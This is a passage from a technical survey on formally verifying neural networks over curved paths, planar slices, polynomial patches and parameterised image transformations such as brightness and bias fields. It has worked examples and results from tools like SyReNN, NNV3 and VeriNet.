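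| 0 to 0.5 | −t² + t + 0.5 | 0.5, at t = 0 |
| 0.5 to 1 | −2t² + t + 0.75 | −0.25, at t = 1 |

The modified network is no longer positive everywhere on the curve. The last polynomial is zero at t ≈ 0.911, and the property fails from there to the end of the curve (and likewise on the left).

### Isolating the roots

For a quadratic curve, the quadratic formula gives every switch. No general formula using arithmetic and radicals exists for degree 5 or higher, so a program has to search for the roots. It can first isolate them by finding non-overlapping intervals that each contain exactly one root and together contain all of them, then narrow each interval by repeated halving. An ordinary numerical solver started from a few guesses might miss a root, which could invalidate the proof.

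Sturm's theorem, from the nineteenth century, counts the roots without finding them. It uses a chain of polynomials starting with s and its derivative. Each later polynomial is the remainder from dividing the one two places before it by the one just before it, with the sign flipped. If s is nonzero at two points, the number of distinct roots between them is the number of sign changes along the chain at the first point minus the number at the second.

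For s = t² − 0.25 the chain is t² − 0.25, 2t, 0.25. At t = −1 the signs are +, −, +, which is two changes. At t = 1 all three are positive, which is no changes, so s has two roots between −1 and 1. At t = 0 the values are −0.25, 0 and 0.25, which is one change once the zero is dropped, so one root lies on each side of zero and both are isolated.

Running this for every neuron would waste computation on neurons that never switch. A faster first test is to rewrite the polynomial on its piece in Bernstein form, as a weighted average of p + 1 numbers with weights that depend on t. The polynomial can't leave the range of those numbers, so if they are all positive, the neuron stays on. On the right half of the parabola, the numbers for t − t² + 0.5 are 0.5, 1 and 0.5, so f is at least 0.5 and at most 1, although its true maximum is 0.75. In the networks that Sotoudeh and Thakur measured, most neurons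 did not switch on straight segments. Whether this also holds for a given curve depends on its length and shape as well as on the network.

A neuron does not switch at every root of its input. In the braking example, starting 50 metres from the obstacle instead of 49 changes the neuron's input to 2.5(t − 2)², which touches zero at two seconds and never goes below it. Leaving out such a root does no harm. The difficult case for floating-point code is two distinct roots so close together that rounding can hide them both.

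Exact arithmetic is also harder on a curve than on a line. If the weights and endpoints are fractions, every breakpoint on a line is a fraction too, but a breakpoint on a curve is a root of a polynomial, which is often irrational. The polynomial's coefficients remain fractions at every depth, because affine layers only multiply and add them and a ReLU either keeps a polynomial or replaces it with zero. A program can therefore store a breakpoint exactly as "the root of this polynomial in this interval", and a careful implementation is both sound and complete for the theoretical network. A more practical version leaves a tiny interval around each root undecided and uses interval bounds there. It is still sound, and it fails only when the property holds by a very small margin.

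### Replacing the curve with chords

The alternative to handling the bend exactly is to replace the curve with short straight chords, run ExactLine on each, and allow for the error. Divide the range of t into steps of length h, and let ℓ(t) be the point on the chord that corresponds to γ(t). If the second derivative γ″ has norm at most M, then

‖γ(t) − ℓ(t)‖ ≤ Mh²/8

This is the standard error bound for linear interpolation. On a step from u to v, the error in each direction is half the second derivative in that direction at some point of the step, times (t − u)(v − t). That product is largest in the middle of the step, where it is h²/4. For the parabola M is 2, so two chords with h = 1 give an error of at most ¼, and the largest gap between the curve and either chord is exactly ¼.

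The second ingredient is a Lipschitz constant L for the network, a number such that the output never changes by more than L times the distance between two inputs. If f is at least m on all the chords, then on the curve

f(γ(t)) ≥ m − LMh²/8

and the right-hand side is positive whenever LMh²/8 is below m.

Suppose L = 10, M = 4, m = 0.05 and t ranges from 0 to 1. The error term is 5h². With ten chords it is 0.05, which equals the margin m. With eleven it is 5/121, or about 0.041, which is below the margin, so the proof succeeds.

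Because the error shrinks with the square of the step, using chords takes far fewer pieces than sampling. A proof from samples would run the network at the midpoint of each step and use the Lipschitz constant to bound the output on the rest of the step. If the curve's speed ‖γ′‖ is at most 4, every point on it lies within 2h of a sample, so the condition is 20h < 0.05 and the proof requires 401 samples. However, each chord requires a full ExactLine analysis instead of the single network run needed for a sample.

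A good value of L is hard to find. Multiplying the norms of the weight matrices quickly gives a sound value, but it can be very large for a deep network. The number of chords grows roughly with the square root of L, so raising L from 10 to 100,000, a factor of ten thousand, increases the number of chords in the example only about ninety times, to 1,001. The bound L only has to hold near the curve, since the points being compared are never more than Mh²/8 apart.

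If f is zero or negative somewhere on a chord, that point is usually not on the curve, so it isn't yet a counterexample. The verifier can run the network on γ(t) for the same t. If the output there is also unacceptable, the property is false. If not, the verifier halves the step and tries again. This loop ends whenever the minimum of f on the curve isn't exactly zero. If the minimum is a positive number μ, the chords have a margin of at least μ − LMh²/8, which exceeds the error term once LMh²/4 is below μ. By the same reasoning, the verifier eventually finds a real counterexample if the minimum is negative.

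On the parabola network, a single chord from (−1, 1) to (1, 1) passes through the bad point (0, 1), so the proof fails. With two chords, f is 0.5 along both. In the Euclidean norm, L is √2, so the error term is about 0.35 and the proof succeeds. The resulting bound is about 0.15, compared with 0.5 from the exact method.

### Tubes

A proof about a curve doesn't cover inputs slightly to one side of it, and noise in the car's distance sensor, for example, can push an input off the curve. A tube is the curve thickened by a ball of radius r, which gives all points γ(t) + e with ‖e‖ ≤ r. It covers any change along the curve combined with any disturbance of size at most r.

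The simplest treatment again uses the Lipschitz constant. Moving a distance r away from the curve changes the output by at most Lr, so a bound of m on the curve becomes m − Lr on the tube. With chords the two errors add up, and the condition is

L(r + Mh²/8) < m

In the numerical example, a radius of 0.001 uses up 0.01 of the margin and raises the number of chords needed from eleven to twelve. A radius of 0.005 uses up the whole margin, so no number of chords is enough.

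Using an ordinary verifier avoids the global constant L. The points Q + α(R − Q) + e, with α between 0 and 1 and every coordinate of e between −ρ and ρ, form a polytope around the chord from Q to R. An affine layer placed in front of the network can produce this polytope from a box, the input format that standard tools expect. If ρ is at least r + Mh²/8, measured in the ℓ∞ norm, the polytopes around all the chords together contain the whole tube. Linear bounds are easy to evaluate on each polytope, because the minimum of w·x + c is the smaller of its values at Q and R, minus ρ times the sum of the absolute values of the entries of w.

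A tube in a 3,072-dimensional image space has 3,072 dimensions, however thin it is, so the fast exact analysis for one-dimensional sets no longer applies. A neuron that switched at a single value of t now has a range of t over which its state depends on e. For the neuron ReLU(x₁) on the parabola, this range is from −r to r. Within that range, the verifier has to relax the neuron or branch on it, as it would in a small ball.

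### Sines, cosines and other smooth curves

The exact method works with any fixed list of functions, not just powers of t, as long as the program can find the roots of their weighted sums. This is because affine layers only form weighted sums of the coordinates and constants, and ReLUs only keep those sums or replace them with zero.

Circular motion is a useful case. In the ACAS Xu experiment with a fixed distance and a changing angle, the input path was straight because the angle was itself an input. A network that took the intruder's position in x and y coordinates would receive points on a true arc, (R cos t, R sin t). Every neuron's value on each piece then has the form A cos t + B sin t + C, with three numbers to store. The substitution u = tan(t/2) turns the equation A cos t + B sin t + C = 0 into

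(C − A)u² + 2Bu + (A + C) = 0

so the quadratic formula finds the switches, of which there are at most two per neuron and piece in a full turn. (The point t = π, where u is infinite, needs a separate check.) Paths that also contain cos 2t and sin 2t lead to polynomials of degree 4 in the same way.

For functions without a convenient root finder, the verifier can substitute a polynomial and put a tube around it to cover the approximation error. For example, t − t³/6 is within 0.00026 of sin t for all t between −0.5 and 0.5. If the verifier uses chords instead, it can bound their error with only a bound on the curve's second derivative. On a circle of radius 1 that bound is 1, so ten equal chords across a quarter circle stay within about 0.0031 of the arc.

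Both the chord bound and the Taylor polynomial assume a smooth curve. Rotating a photograph usually produces a curve with kinks, because the interpolation formula for a pixel changes whenever its sampling point moves from one cell of the pixel grid to another. The chord bound isn't guaranteed to hold across a kink. *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks*, by Balunović, Baader and colleagues, presents a separate method for such transformations that combines sampling with optimisation to compute sound linear relaxations.

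### Experiments on bent paths

The polynomial, chord and tube constructions above are derivations. The closest experiments use paths that start straight and bend inside a network. In *Robustness Certification of Generative Models*, Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2020) pass a segment between two codes in a latent space through a decoder, which turns codes into images. The output is a chain of straight pieces that can bend thousands of times, and this chain is the input set for a second network that detects attributes of the image. Their verifier, ApproxLine, cuts the pieces as ExactLine does, but it can also replace runs of short pieces with boxes to save memory.

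Their results show that the convex-hull obstacle matters beyond toy examples. On 100 pairs of handwritten digits, they compared ApproxLine with Zonotope and DeepZono, two verifiers that enclose the path in a single convex set at each layer. Neither convex method could prove anything. Exact propagation of the chain gave perfect precision but took more than twice as long as ApproxLine.

The input specifications in this preprint are all straight segments, but its propagation step handles each piece separately. In principle, it could therefore also start from a chain of chords, or from boxes that each contain a stretch of the true curve. Using boxes would make the result sound for the curve without a Lipschitz constant, though the six boxes on the parabola suggest that the stretches might have to be short.

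*Robustness Certification with Generative Models* (Mirman, Hägele and colleagues, 2021), the version published at the programming-languages conference PLDI, calls the verifier GenProve. According to its abstract, GenProve captures "infinite non-convex sets of activation vectors". These sets are inside the network and are bent even when the input is straight. The abstract doesn't specify whether the input path may also be curved.

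## Planes, polytopes and curved patches

Sotoudeh and Thakur checked the ACAS Xu network along a grid of lines, but not in the squares between them. A two-dimensional slice of the input space includes those squares. Each linear region of a piecewise-linear network meets the slice in a polygon, and the network is affine on that polygon, so a finite list of polygons, each with its affine map, describes the output at every point of the slice.

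*A Symbolic Neural Network Representation* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) describes a network on an input region X of any dimension by a list of pairs (P₁, F₁), …, (Pₙ, Fₙ). The polytopes Pᵢ cover X and overlap only along their boundaries, and the affine map Fᵢ equals the network everywhere on Pᵢ. A convex property of the output holds on all of X exactly when it holds at the corners of every Pᵢ. On a line segment, the Pᵢ are the pieces between ExactLine's breakpoints, so their corners are the breakpoints.

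### Cutting a polygon

The tool *SyReNN* computes the list for two-dimensional regions. It stores a polygon as its corners in counterclockwise order and processes the network one layer at a time. At a ReLU layer, it evaluates each neuron's input at the corners. If the input is positive at one corner and negative at another, the neuron switches on or off along a straight line through the polygon.

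The tool finds that line by checking the polygon's edges in order until it reaches one where the sign changes, then locating the crossing with the same division that ExactLine uses on a segment. A line enters and leaves a convex polygon once, so there are exactly two crossings. The tool adds both as new corners and divides the polygon between them. It puts the two pieces back in a queue and repeats the test until no neuron in the layer changes sign inside any polygon. The layer is then affine on each polygon, and the tool passes the polygons to the next layer.

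When no neuron changes sign, the tool only needs to check each corner of each polygon. The number of cuts grows exponentially in the worst case, but *SyReNN* reports that this did not happen in practice.

### A square cut by two neurons

Let X be the unit square, and take two neurons and an output:

a = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 0.5),  b = max(0, x₁ − x₂),  y = 2a − b

The input to a is −0.5 at the corner (0, 0) and positive at the other three. The line where this input is zero crosses the square's edges at (½, 0) and (0, ½) and cuts off a triangle. The input to b is zero along the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1), which divides both the triangle and the remaining pentagon. The two lines meet at (¼, ¼) and divide the square into four polygons.

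| Neurons that are on | Corners | Formula for y | y at the corners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | (0, 0), (¼, ¼), (0, ½) | 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| b | (0, 0), (½, 0), (¼, ¼) | x₂ − x₁ | 0, −½, 0 |
| a and b | (½, 0), (1, 0), (1, 1), (¼, ¼) | x₁ + 3x₂ − 1 | −½, 0, 3, 0 |
| a | (¼, ¼), (1, 1), (0, 1), (0, ½) | 2x₁ + 2x₂ − 1 | 0, 3, 1, 0 |

The lowest value in the last column is −½, so y never falls below −½ on the square, and the property y > −0.6 holds. Checking only the four corners of the original square would miss the negative values, because y is 0, 0, 3 and 1 there. Interval bounds are too loose to prove the property, since a ≥ 0 and b ≤ 1 give only y ≥ −1.

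Suppose the next layer contains the neuron max(0, y). Only the third polygon has corners with both positive and negative values of y. In that polygon, y = 0 on the line x₁ + 3x₂ = 1, which splits it into two triangles along the segment from (1, 0) to (¼, ¼). The other three polygons stay whole.

### Why three dimensions are harder

The algorithm relies on listing a polygon's corners in order. Each edge then joins two neighbours in the list, so the tool doesn't have to store edges separately. The edges and faces of a three-dimensional solid can't be read directly from a list of its corners. A ten-dimensional box has 1,024 corners and 5,120 edges, as well as faces of every dimension from two to nine.

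In principle, the method generalises to higher dimensions. A program can cut a solid by cutting each of its faces with the two-dimensional algorithm, then cut a four-dimensional polytope by cutting each of its solid faces, and so on. Sotoudeh and Thakur tried this and found that keeping track of all the faces took too much work. They knew of no compact way to store a higher-dimensional polytope that would let a program recover every face.

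A program could instead store each polytope as a list of linear inequalities. Cutting is then easy, because it only adds one inequality, but applying a layer is harder and rounding errors cause more trouble. A slightly wrong inequality describes a plane that gets further from the true one with distance, whereas an error in a corner only moves that corner slightly. In a space of thousands of dimensions, the errors in the inequalities build up from layer to layer.

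### Aircraft advisories and controllers

For eight ACAS Xu scenarios, Sotoudeh and Thakur fixed the aircraft's speeds and the intruder's heading and varied the intruder's position over a plane. Each slice contained between 30,769 and 38,965 polygons, which took 10.2 to 13.0 seconds to compute on 16 processor cores. The maps show which advisory the network gives at every position, not just at sampled points. In one map, the boundary between "strong left" and "strong right" is asymmetrical.

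Sotoudeh and Thakur compared these maps with ones from DeepPoly, the verifier based on linear bounds. DeepPoly could not determine the advisory anywhere when applied to a whole slice at once. Dividing the slice into 25 × 25 parts took 8 to 10 seconds and still left most of the interesting area undecided. Using 100 × 100 parts took 128 to 153 seconds and produced a usable but imprecise map. As they acknowledge, the comparison favours the exact method because DeepPoly is designed to answer yes-or-no questions about small, high-dimensional regions.

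The list of polygons also gives the exact set of outputs, because an affine map sends a polygon to the convex hull of its transformed corners. The method can therefore follow a controller over many time steps. Let f be the controller and E an affine model of the physics, so a state x becomes T(x) = E(x, f(x)) after one step. T is piecewise linear, so the states reachable in one step form a finite union of polygons, which are the input regions for the next step. If any of these polygons overlaps the unsafe states, the controller can fail.

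One experiment used a network that balances an inverted pendulum. The angle and angular velocity both started between −0.35 and 0.35 and had to stay between −0.5 and 0.5. The table gives the number of steps that each method checked within an hour for this and two other controllers.

| Controller | Steps with the polygon method | Steps with Reluplex |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 51 (counterexample found) | 2 |
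| Quadcopter | 25 | 6 |
| Satellite | 13 | 4 |

The polygon method reused each step's result in the next, whereas Reluplex had to start again for every number of steps. The polygon method took about half an hour to find the pendulum's failure at step 51, far more steps than Reluplex could handle. The systems were easy in other respects, because each had a two-dimensional state and affine physics, and Sotoudeh and Thakur replaced the networks' tanh activations with a piecewise-linear approximation. Reluplex dates from 2017, and later verifiers are much faster.

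### Repairing a network over a polygon

A list of corners can also guide a repair. In the unit-square example, suppose y should never be negative. The output is y = 2a + w·b, where w is currently −1. Changing w doesn't move the cuts, so the corners stay the same. At (½, 0), y equals ½w, which requires w ≥ 0, and at (1, 0), y equals 1 + w, which requires w ≥ −1. At every other corner b is zero, so w has no effect. The smallest sufficient change is therefore to raise w to 0, which makes y nonnegative at all of the square's infinitely many points.

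Changing a weight in an earlier layer would normally move the cuts. Sotoudeh and Thakur avoid this with what they call a masking network, which computes every value once with the original weights, to determine which neurons are on, and once with the repaired weights, to produce the output. The polygons therefore stay fixed during the repair. If only one neuron's weights change, the output at each corner is an affine function of the change, so each corner contributes linear constraints.

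There were often more than 30,000 corners, too many for a general solver, so Sotoudeh and Thakur changed one weight at a time and chose the change that satisfied the most constraints. They tried to remove the pockets of strong turns from the ACAS Xu network, remove the band of weak left turns behind the aircraft, and make the boundary symmetrical. They then tested each repair on a second slice, where both aircraft flew 50 kilometres per hour faster.

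| Repair | Constraints met on the repaired slice | Constraints met on the faster slice | Mean time per weight (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pockets | 99.6% → 99.994% | 99.3% → 99.7% | 23.6 |
| Band | 99.6% → 99.98% | 99.7% → 99.8% | 15.9 |
| Symmetry | 88.5% → 97.0% | 88.9% → 95.6% | 4.7 |

Changing five weights was enough to nearly eliminate the pockets. But none of the repairs met every constraint, so none guarantees the desired property for the whole slice. The symmetry repair also introduced a small new patch of "strong right" on the faster slice.

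Sotoudeh and Thakur's later *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) closes this gap with linear programming. It finds the smallest change to one layer that satisfies every corner constraint, or shows that no change to that layer satisfies them all. The repaired network still has the doubled structure. *Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Tao, Nawas and colleagues, 2023) instead produces an ordinary network with new weights, and can change several layers.

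### Slices of larger networks

*SplineCam* (Humayun, Balestriero and colleagues, 2023) computes the same kind of partition for much larger networks. It draws the zero lines of all the next layer's neurons across a polygon at once, rather than cutting the polygon with one neuron at a time, and finds the points where the lines cross. A graphics processor can do this in parallel. The tool then joins the points into a graph and searches for the smallest loops, each of which encloses one new polygon.

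SplineCam found 132,000 polygons in 134 seconds for a randomly initialised network with 8,002 inputs and one layer of 1,000 neurons. It took about seven minutes to find 1,000 polygons for VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Humayun and colleagues replaced one of VGG16's max-pooling layers with average pooling for simplicity, so these polygons belong to a slightly different network from the standard one. For the smaller VGG11, the time grew in proportion to the slice's area.

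SplineCam is a visualisation tool, but its polygons would support the same corner check as SyReNN's. The main limitation is how little variation a plane in image space contains. Humayun and colleagues often choose the plane through three photographs, and every other point on it is a weighted combination of the three. When they sampled the boundary between two cat breeds, the samples were blends of cats. A proof over such a plane covers all the blends, but not the images produced when a cat turns its head. Adding dimensions would allow more variation, and *On the Geometry of Deep Learning* (2024) lists an efficient extension to higher-dimensional slices as future research.

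### Star sets

A star set describes a polytope of any dimension without listing its corners. Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026), in *NNV3*, define it as the set of all points

x = c + α₁v₁ + … + αₘvₘ  with  Pα ≤ q

The anchor c is a fixed point, the generators vᵢ are directions, and the linear inequalities Pα ≤ q limit how far x can move along them. For the unit square, the anchor is (0, 0), the generators are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the inequalities keep α₁ and α₂ between 0 and 1.

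An affine layer transforms the anchor and generators and leaves the inequalities unchanged. At a ReLU, the neuron's input is a linear function of α, so a linear program can find its range. If the range includes both signs, the exact method makes two copies of the star. For neuron a in the example, one copy gains the inequality α₁ + α₂ ≥ 0.5 and keeps the neuron's value. The other gains α₁ + α₂ ≤ 0.5 and sets the value to zero. Repeating this for b produces four stars, which correspond to the four polygons in the table. Each split adds only one inequality to each copy, whatever the dimension, but the number of copies can reach 2ᵛ for a network of v neurons.

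The relaxed method keeps a single star. It adds a coefficient for the neuron's output and confines it to a triangle around the ReLU's graph. The triangle's top side is the upper line that DeepPoly and CROWN also use, and the other two sides lie along that graph.

In the example, this gives y ≥ −¾, which lies between the interval bound of −1 and the exact minimum of −½. This bound is still too loose to prove y > −0.6. The minimum occurs at (½, 0), where the triangle allows b to be as large as ¾ although its true value is ½.

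An ImageStar is a star set whose anchor and generators are images, stored with their height, width and colour channels so that convolutional layers can act on them directly. An ImageStar with two generators is a flat two-dimensional patch, regardless of how many pixels the images have. VolumeStar adds a time dimension for video. Star sets can describe low-dimensional families of images, but many published tests use norm balls, which need a generator for each input value that can change.

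NNV3, released in 2026, is the latest version of a MATLAB verifier built around star sets. Tumlin and colleagues tested it on two ACAS Xu properties, with 20 instances each and a 900-second limit per instance.

| Method | Property 3: proved / refuted / undecided | Property 4: proved / refuted / undecided | Mean time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds (MathWorks library) | 0 / 3 / 17 | 0 / 1 / 19 | 0.06 and 0.07 |
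| Relaxed stars | 10 / 3 / 7 | 9 / 3 / 8 | 0.69 and 0.90 |
| Exact stars | 8 / 3 / 9 | 9 / 3 / 8 | 58 and 84 |

The exact method proved two fewer instances of property 3 than the relaxed one because it timed out on the nine it left undecided. Its mean times evidently exclude these timeouts, since nine alone would bring the average above 400 seconds. The added precision is therefore useful only when there are few enough splits to finish within the time limit.

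Relaxed stars were much less successful on a set of 30 convolutional-network problems, finding ten counterexamples but proving nothing. At each of three small noise levels, VolumeStar proved robustness for seven of ten four-frame digit videos and left the other three videos undecided. Ladner and colleagues ranked NNV fifth in the 2026 verification competition. They ranked nnenum, another tool based on star sets, eleventh, though it entered only about half of the benchmarks. The second-placed tool, vibecheck, combines star sets with several other techniques.

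### Polynomial zonotopes

Every set so far in this section has been flat. The surface (α₁, α₂, α₁α₂), with both parameters between −1 and 1, is a curved patch shaped like a saddle. Its convex hull contains (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, −1), but the only point of the patch whose first two coordinates are zero is (0, 0, 0). A star set that contains the patch must also contain this hull, so it includes points that are not on the patch, just as the hull of a parabola includes points that are not on the parabola.

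The exact method for polynomial curves doesn't extend easily to this patch. On a curve, a neuron switches at isolated values of t that a root finder can list. On the saddle, a neuron with input x₃ − 0.25 switches along the curve α₁α₂ = 0.25, which cuts the parameter square into pieces with curved sides. Checking the corners of these pieces isn't enough to decide whether a property holds, and later neurons cut the pieces along further curves.

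Verification with polynomial zonotopes keeps the input's curved shape but approximates the neurons' effect on it. *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes* (Kochdumper, Schilling et al., 2022) represents a set as a constant vector plus a weighted sum of generator vectors. Each generator's coefficient is a product of powers of shared parameters between −1 and 1, with the exponents stored in a table. The saddle needs three generators, with coefficients α₁, α₂ and α₁α₂. Additional generators, each with its own parameter, represent independent errors.

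Affine layers again transform only the vectors. A ReLU whose input keeps the same sign is also exact. Otherwise, the method finds the input's range [l, u], replaces the ReLU with a quadratic function and adds an interval that covers the error. One choice is the parabola that touches zero at l and reaches u at u. For the range from −1 to 1, this is

g(s) = (s + 1)²/4

and the true ReLU lies at most ¼ below it. An ordinary zonotope, which uses a linear approximation, needs a band around the ReLU that is twice as high.

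Quadratic approximations give a tighter bound than linear ones for the parabola network from the previous section, whose output on the curve is ReLU(t) + ReLU(−t) − t² + 0.5. The two quadratic approximations add up to t²/2 + ½, and their errors together subtract at most ½, so the output is at least ½ − t²/2, which is never below 0. The linear approximations give a lower bound of only −0.5, a value that the convex hull also allows. The true minimum is 0.5, but the quadratic bound of 0 is just too low to prove that the output is positive. Splitting the curve at t = 0 would remove the error, because neither neuron changes sign on either half of the curve.

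Squaring makes the representation grow, because the square of a sum of h terms has about h²/2 distinct products, and the degree can double with each layer. Kochdumper and colleagues therefore recommend repeatedly simplifying the set in deep networks, which loses some precision. They also handle sigmoid and tanh activations, for which fitting the quadratic to ten sample points usually gave better results.

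They are mainly applied to controllers in a loop with a physical system, where curved input regions arise without anyone specifying them. Even if the initial states form a box, the network and the physics bend it, and the bent set becomes the controller's input region at the next step. Kochdumper and colleagues report that their method outperformed others on several benchmarks of this kind. The approach has had less influence on single-pass verification. CORA, a verifier from one of the same research groups, came sixth in the 2026 competition using ordinary zonotopes, which are convex.

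### Bernstein polynomials

A verifier can use the Bernstein form to test whether a neuron switches on a patch, just as it can for a curve. A polynomial of degree p in each of d parameters has (p + 1)ᵈ Bernstein coefficients. Suppose a neuron's input is u² − uv + v² + 0.3 on the unit square. Its nine coefficients range from 0.05 to 1.3, so the neuron stays on over the whole patch, where the true minimum of the input is 0.3. If the coefficients have mixed signs, the verifier can divide the square and recompute them for each part. With ten parameters and degree 2, however, each neuron has 59,049 coefficients.

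Bernstein polynomials can also approximate the network itself. The degree-n approximation uses a function's values at n + 1 evenly spaced points as its coefficients. For a ReLU between −1 and 1 with n = 2, these values are 0, 0 and 1, giving the polynomial (s + 1)²/4, the same parabola as before. According to Kochdumper and colleagues, two tools for neural-network controllers use this idea. POLAR approximates individual neurons, while ReachNN* approximates the whole network.

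Approximating the whole network with a polynomial of degree n avoids layer-by-layer analysis and works with any activation function. But sound bounds require a Lipschitz constant L for the network. For one input between 0 and 1, the error is at most L/(2√n), so with L = 10, guaranteeing an error of at most 0.05 takes a polynomial of degree 10,000. With d inputs, the number of samples is (n + 1)ᵈ, so this approach suits controllers with very few inputs.

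### Regions bounded by polynomial inequalities

Some curved regions have no convenient parameters. One example is the set of states from which the braking car can still stop in time. At a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared, a car with speed v needs v²/10 metres to stop, so the region consists of all distances d and speeds v with v² ≤ 10d, and one side of it is a parabola.

Mosaic, which Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) present in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, verifies piecewise-linear networks over regions like this. It represents the region as a logical formula made of polynomial inequalities, which may also relate the network's inputs to its outputs. It replaces these inequalities with linear ones so that an existing verifier can handle the network and its ReLUs.

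For the car, the tangents to the parabola at speeds of 0, 10 and 20 give the inequalities d ≥ 0, d ≥ 2v − 10 and d ≥ 4v − 40. These allow a car travelling at 15 metres per second with 20 metres left, although it needs 22.5 metres to stop. Any violation the linear verifier finds there is a false alarm, so Mosaic checks possible counterexample regions exactly against the original polynomials. The network is affine on each linear region, so substituting its formula into the inequalities leaves only polynomials to check. This exact check makes the method sound and complete.

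Teuber and colleagues applied it to networks that advise aircraft to climb or descend to avoid collisions. They derived the polynomial conditions from a proof about the aircraft's motion, so a network that satisfies them is safe for unlimited time, whereas the pendulum check covered a fixed number of steps. They proved safety in two scenarios and, in unsafe scenarios, listed all the regions where the network's advice violates the conditions.

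## Brightness, colour and blur as layers in front of the network

To verify a classifier against the brightening, tinting or blurring of a photograph, one can write the transformation as extra network layers placed in front of the classifier. These layers take only the parameters θ as input and output the changed image. The original photograph's pixel values are constants in the layers' weights and biases. If g is the function computed by the new layers and f is the classifier, the joined network computes f(g(θ)), and the verifier has to show that the output is acceptable for every θ in a box. Ordinary verifiers can already check properties of this form, and here the box usually has one to four dimensions instead of thousands.

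Mohapatra and colleagues call the added layers semantic perturbation layers. Their framework, Semantify-NN, works with any norm-ball verifier that can bound the activation functions in these layers. Each photograph needs its own joined network, so a proof covers only changes to that photograph.

### An image with three pixels

Take an image of three grey pixels, (0.2, 0.5, 0.9), where 0 is black and 1 is white. A small classifier checks whether the middle pixel is darker than the average of its neighbours. Its score is

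y = x₁ − 2x₂ + x₃

which is 0.1 for this image, and the property to prove is that y stays positive. Multiplying the contrast by α and adding β to the brightness turns each pixel x into αx + β. As a layer with two inputs, this is

x₁′ = 0.2α + β,  x₂′ = 0.5α + β,  x₃′ = 0.9α + β

As α ranges from 0.8 to 1.2 and β from −0.1 to 0.1, the images form a flat two-dimensional patch. Substituting the layer into the score gives y = 0.1α, because β cancels. The score is at least 0.08, so the property holds.

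Converting the change into separate pixel ranges loses this cancellation. The pixels then range over [0.06, 0.34], [0.3, 0.7] and [0.62, 1.18], and the lowest score is 0.06 − 1.4 + 0.62 = −0.72. That minimum combines the middle pixel at its brightest with its neighbours at their darkest, which no single choice of α and β produces.

Adding the layer doesn't help a verifier that uses only interval bounds. It computes the same three pixel ranges after the layer and gets −0.72 again. *Robust Training of Neural Networks against Bias Field Perturbations* (Henriksen and Lomuscio, 2023) proves that, for brightness changes and any network behind the layer, interval bounds give the same result as for the whole ℓ∞ ball. Linear bounds do better, because β cancels during back-substitution. Input splitting also becomes practical, since there are only two ranges to divide.

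### Clipping

At α = 1.2 and β = 0.1, the third pixel has the value 1.18, which is brighter than white. Image software would replace it with 1. This clipping is piecewise linear, and two ReLUs reproduce it exactly:

min(max(v, 0), 1) = ReLU(v) − ReLU(v − 1)

In the example, clipping changes the answer. Once the third pixel reaches 1, the score becomes 1 − 0.8α − β, which is −0.06 at α = 1.2 and β = 0.1. A proof that omits the clipping layer would be valid for the unclipped values but not for the images the software produces.

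The joined network is still piecewise linear. The line 0.9α + β = 1 divides the rectangle of parameters into two polygons, and the SyReNN corner check from the previous section would find the failure at one of their corners.

### How the pixels depend on the parameters

Changing the contrast multiplies each pixel by a parameter. Once the image is fixed, each pixel is a constant, so the result is affine in the parameter. Many other changes become simple in the same way.

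| Change | Parameters | Set of images | Layers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness and contrast | 2 | Flat patch, folded where pixels clip | Affine, then clipping |
| Cubic bias field | 16 | Flat 16-dimensional patch, folded where pixels clip | Affine, then clipping |
| Blending with a blurred copy | 1 | Straight segment | Affine |
| Saturation | 1 | Segment that bends where a pixel reaches its limit | Clipping, then affine |
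| Hue or lightness | 1 | Chain of straight pieces | ReLU and affine |
| Blur with a varying width | 1 or more | Usually curved | Nonlinear, or an approximation |

The transformation in every row except the last is a piecewise-linear function of the parameters, so the layers reproduce it without relaxation. Rotation is harder because pixels move across the grid. The next section covers it.

### Bias fields

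A bias field is a smooth change in intensity across an image, such as light falling from one side. In MRI scans it comes from uneven sensitivity in the scanner's radio-frequency coils, and VeriVITAL's *Medical Imaging* documentation lists it among the clinically relevant perturbations. The usual model multiplies the pixel in row i and column j of an n × m image by a polynomial in its position:

Σ aₜᵤ (i/n)ᵗ (j/m)ᵘ, with t and u running from 0 to 3

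The polynomial is nonlinear in pixel position but linear in its 16 coefficients, so a single fully connected layer that takes those coefficients as inputs produces every image in the family.

*Bias Field Robustness Verification of Large Neural Image Classifiers* (2021) introduced this encoding for verification and added it to the verifier VeriNet. The extended tool could analyse networks with up to 11 million parameters and 6.5 million ReLUs, trained on small photographs, ImageNet and MRI scans. These figures don't measure the share of images it proves safe.

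The VeriNet team also proposed a bias-field benchmark for the 2022 verification competition. According to *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022), each problem was a joined network with 16 inputs and about 45,000 nodes, and tools had five minutes to solve it. The input was an ordinary box, so competing tools needed no special support for bias fields. The constant coefficient could differ from 1 by up to ε = 0.06. In the 2021 set-up that the benchmark follows, each of the other 15 coefficients could differ from 0 by up to ε/15, so no pixel could change by more than 12% of its value (2ε).

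Henriksen and Lomuscio used the same layers during training. They added a penalty for images that they could not prove safe with the current bounds, and compared interval bounds with a form of linear bounds. The table shows the results for the largest bias fields they tried, on a medium-sized network for CIFAR-10 and a network that sorts brain scans into four tumour classes.

| Training method | CIFAR-10: accuracy / proved robust | Brain scans: accuracy / proved robust |
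|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.9% / 0.0% | 97.8% / 0.0% |
| With interval bounds | 46.3% / 35.2% | 87.4% / 44.3% |
| With linear bounds | 76.6% / 62.9% | 97.4% / 96.6% |

The difference between the last two rows fits the theorem about interval bounds, which penalise the network for images that no bias field produces. The zeros in the first row mean only that an incomplete verifier could prove nothing, so they don't show that a bias field can fool the ordinary network on every image.

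### Blur as a straight segment

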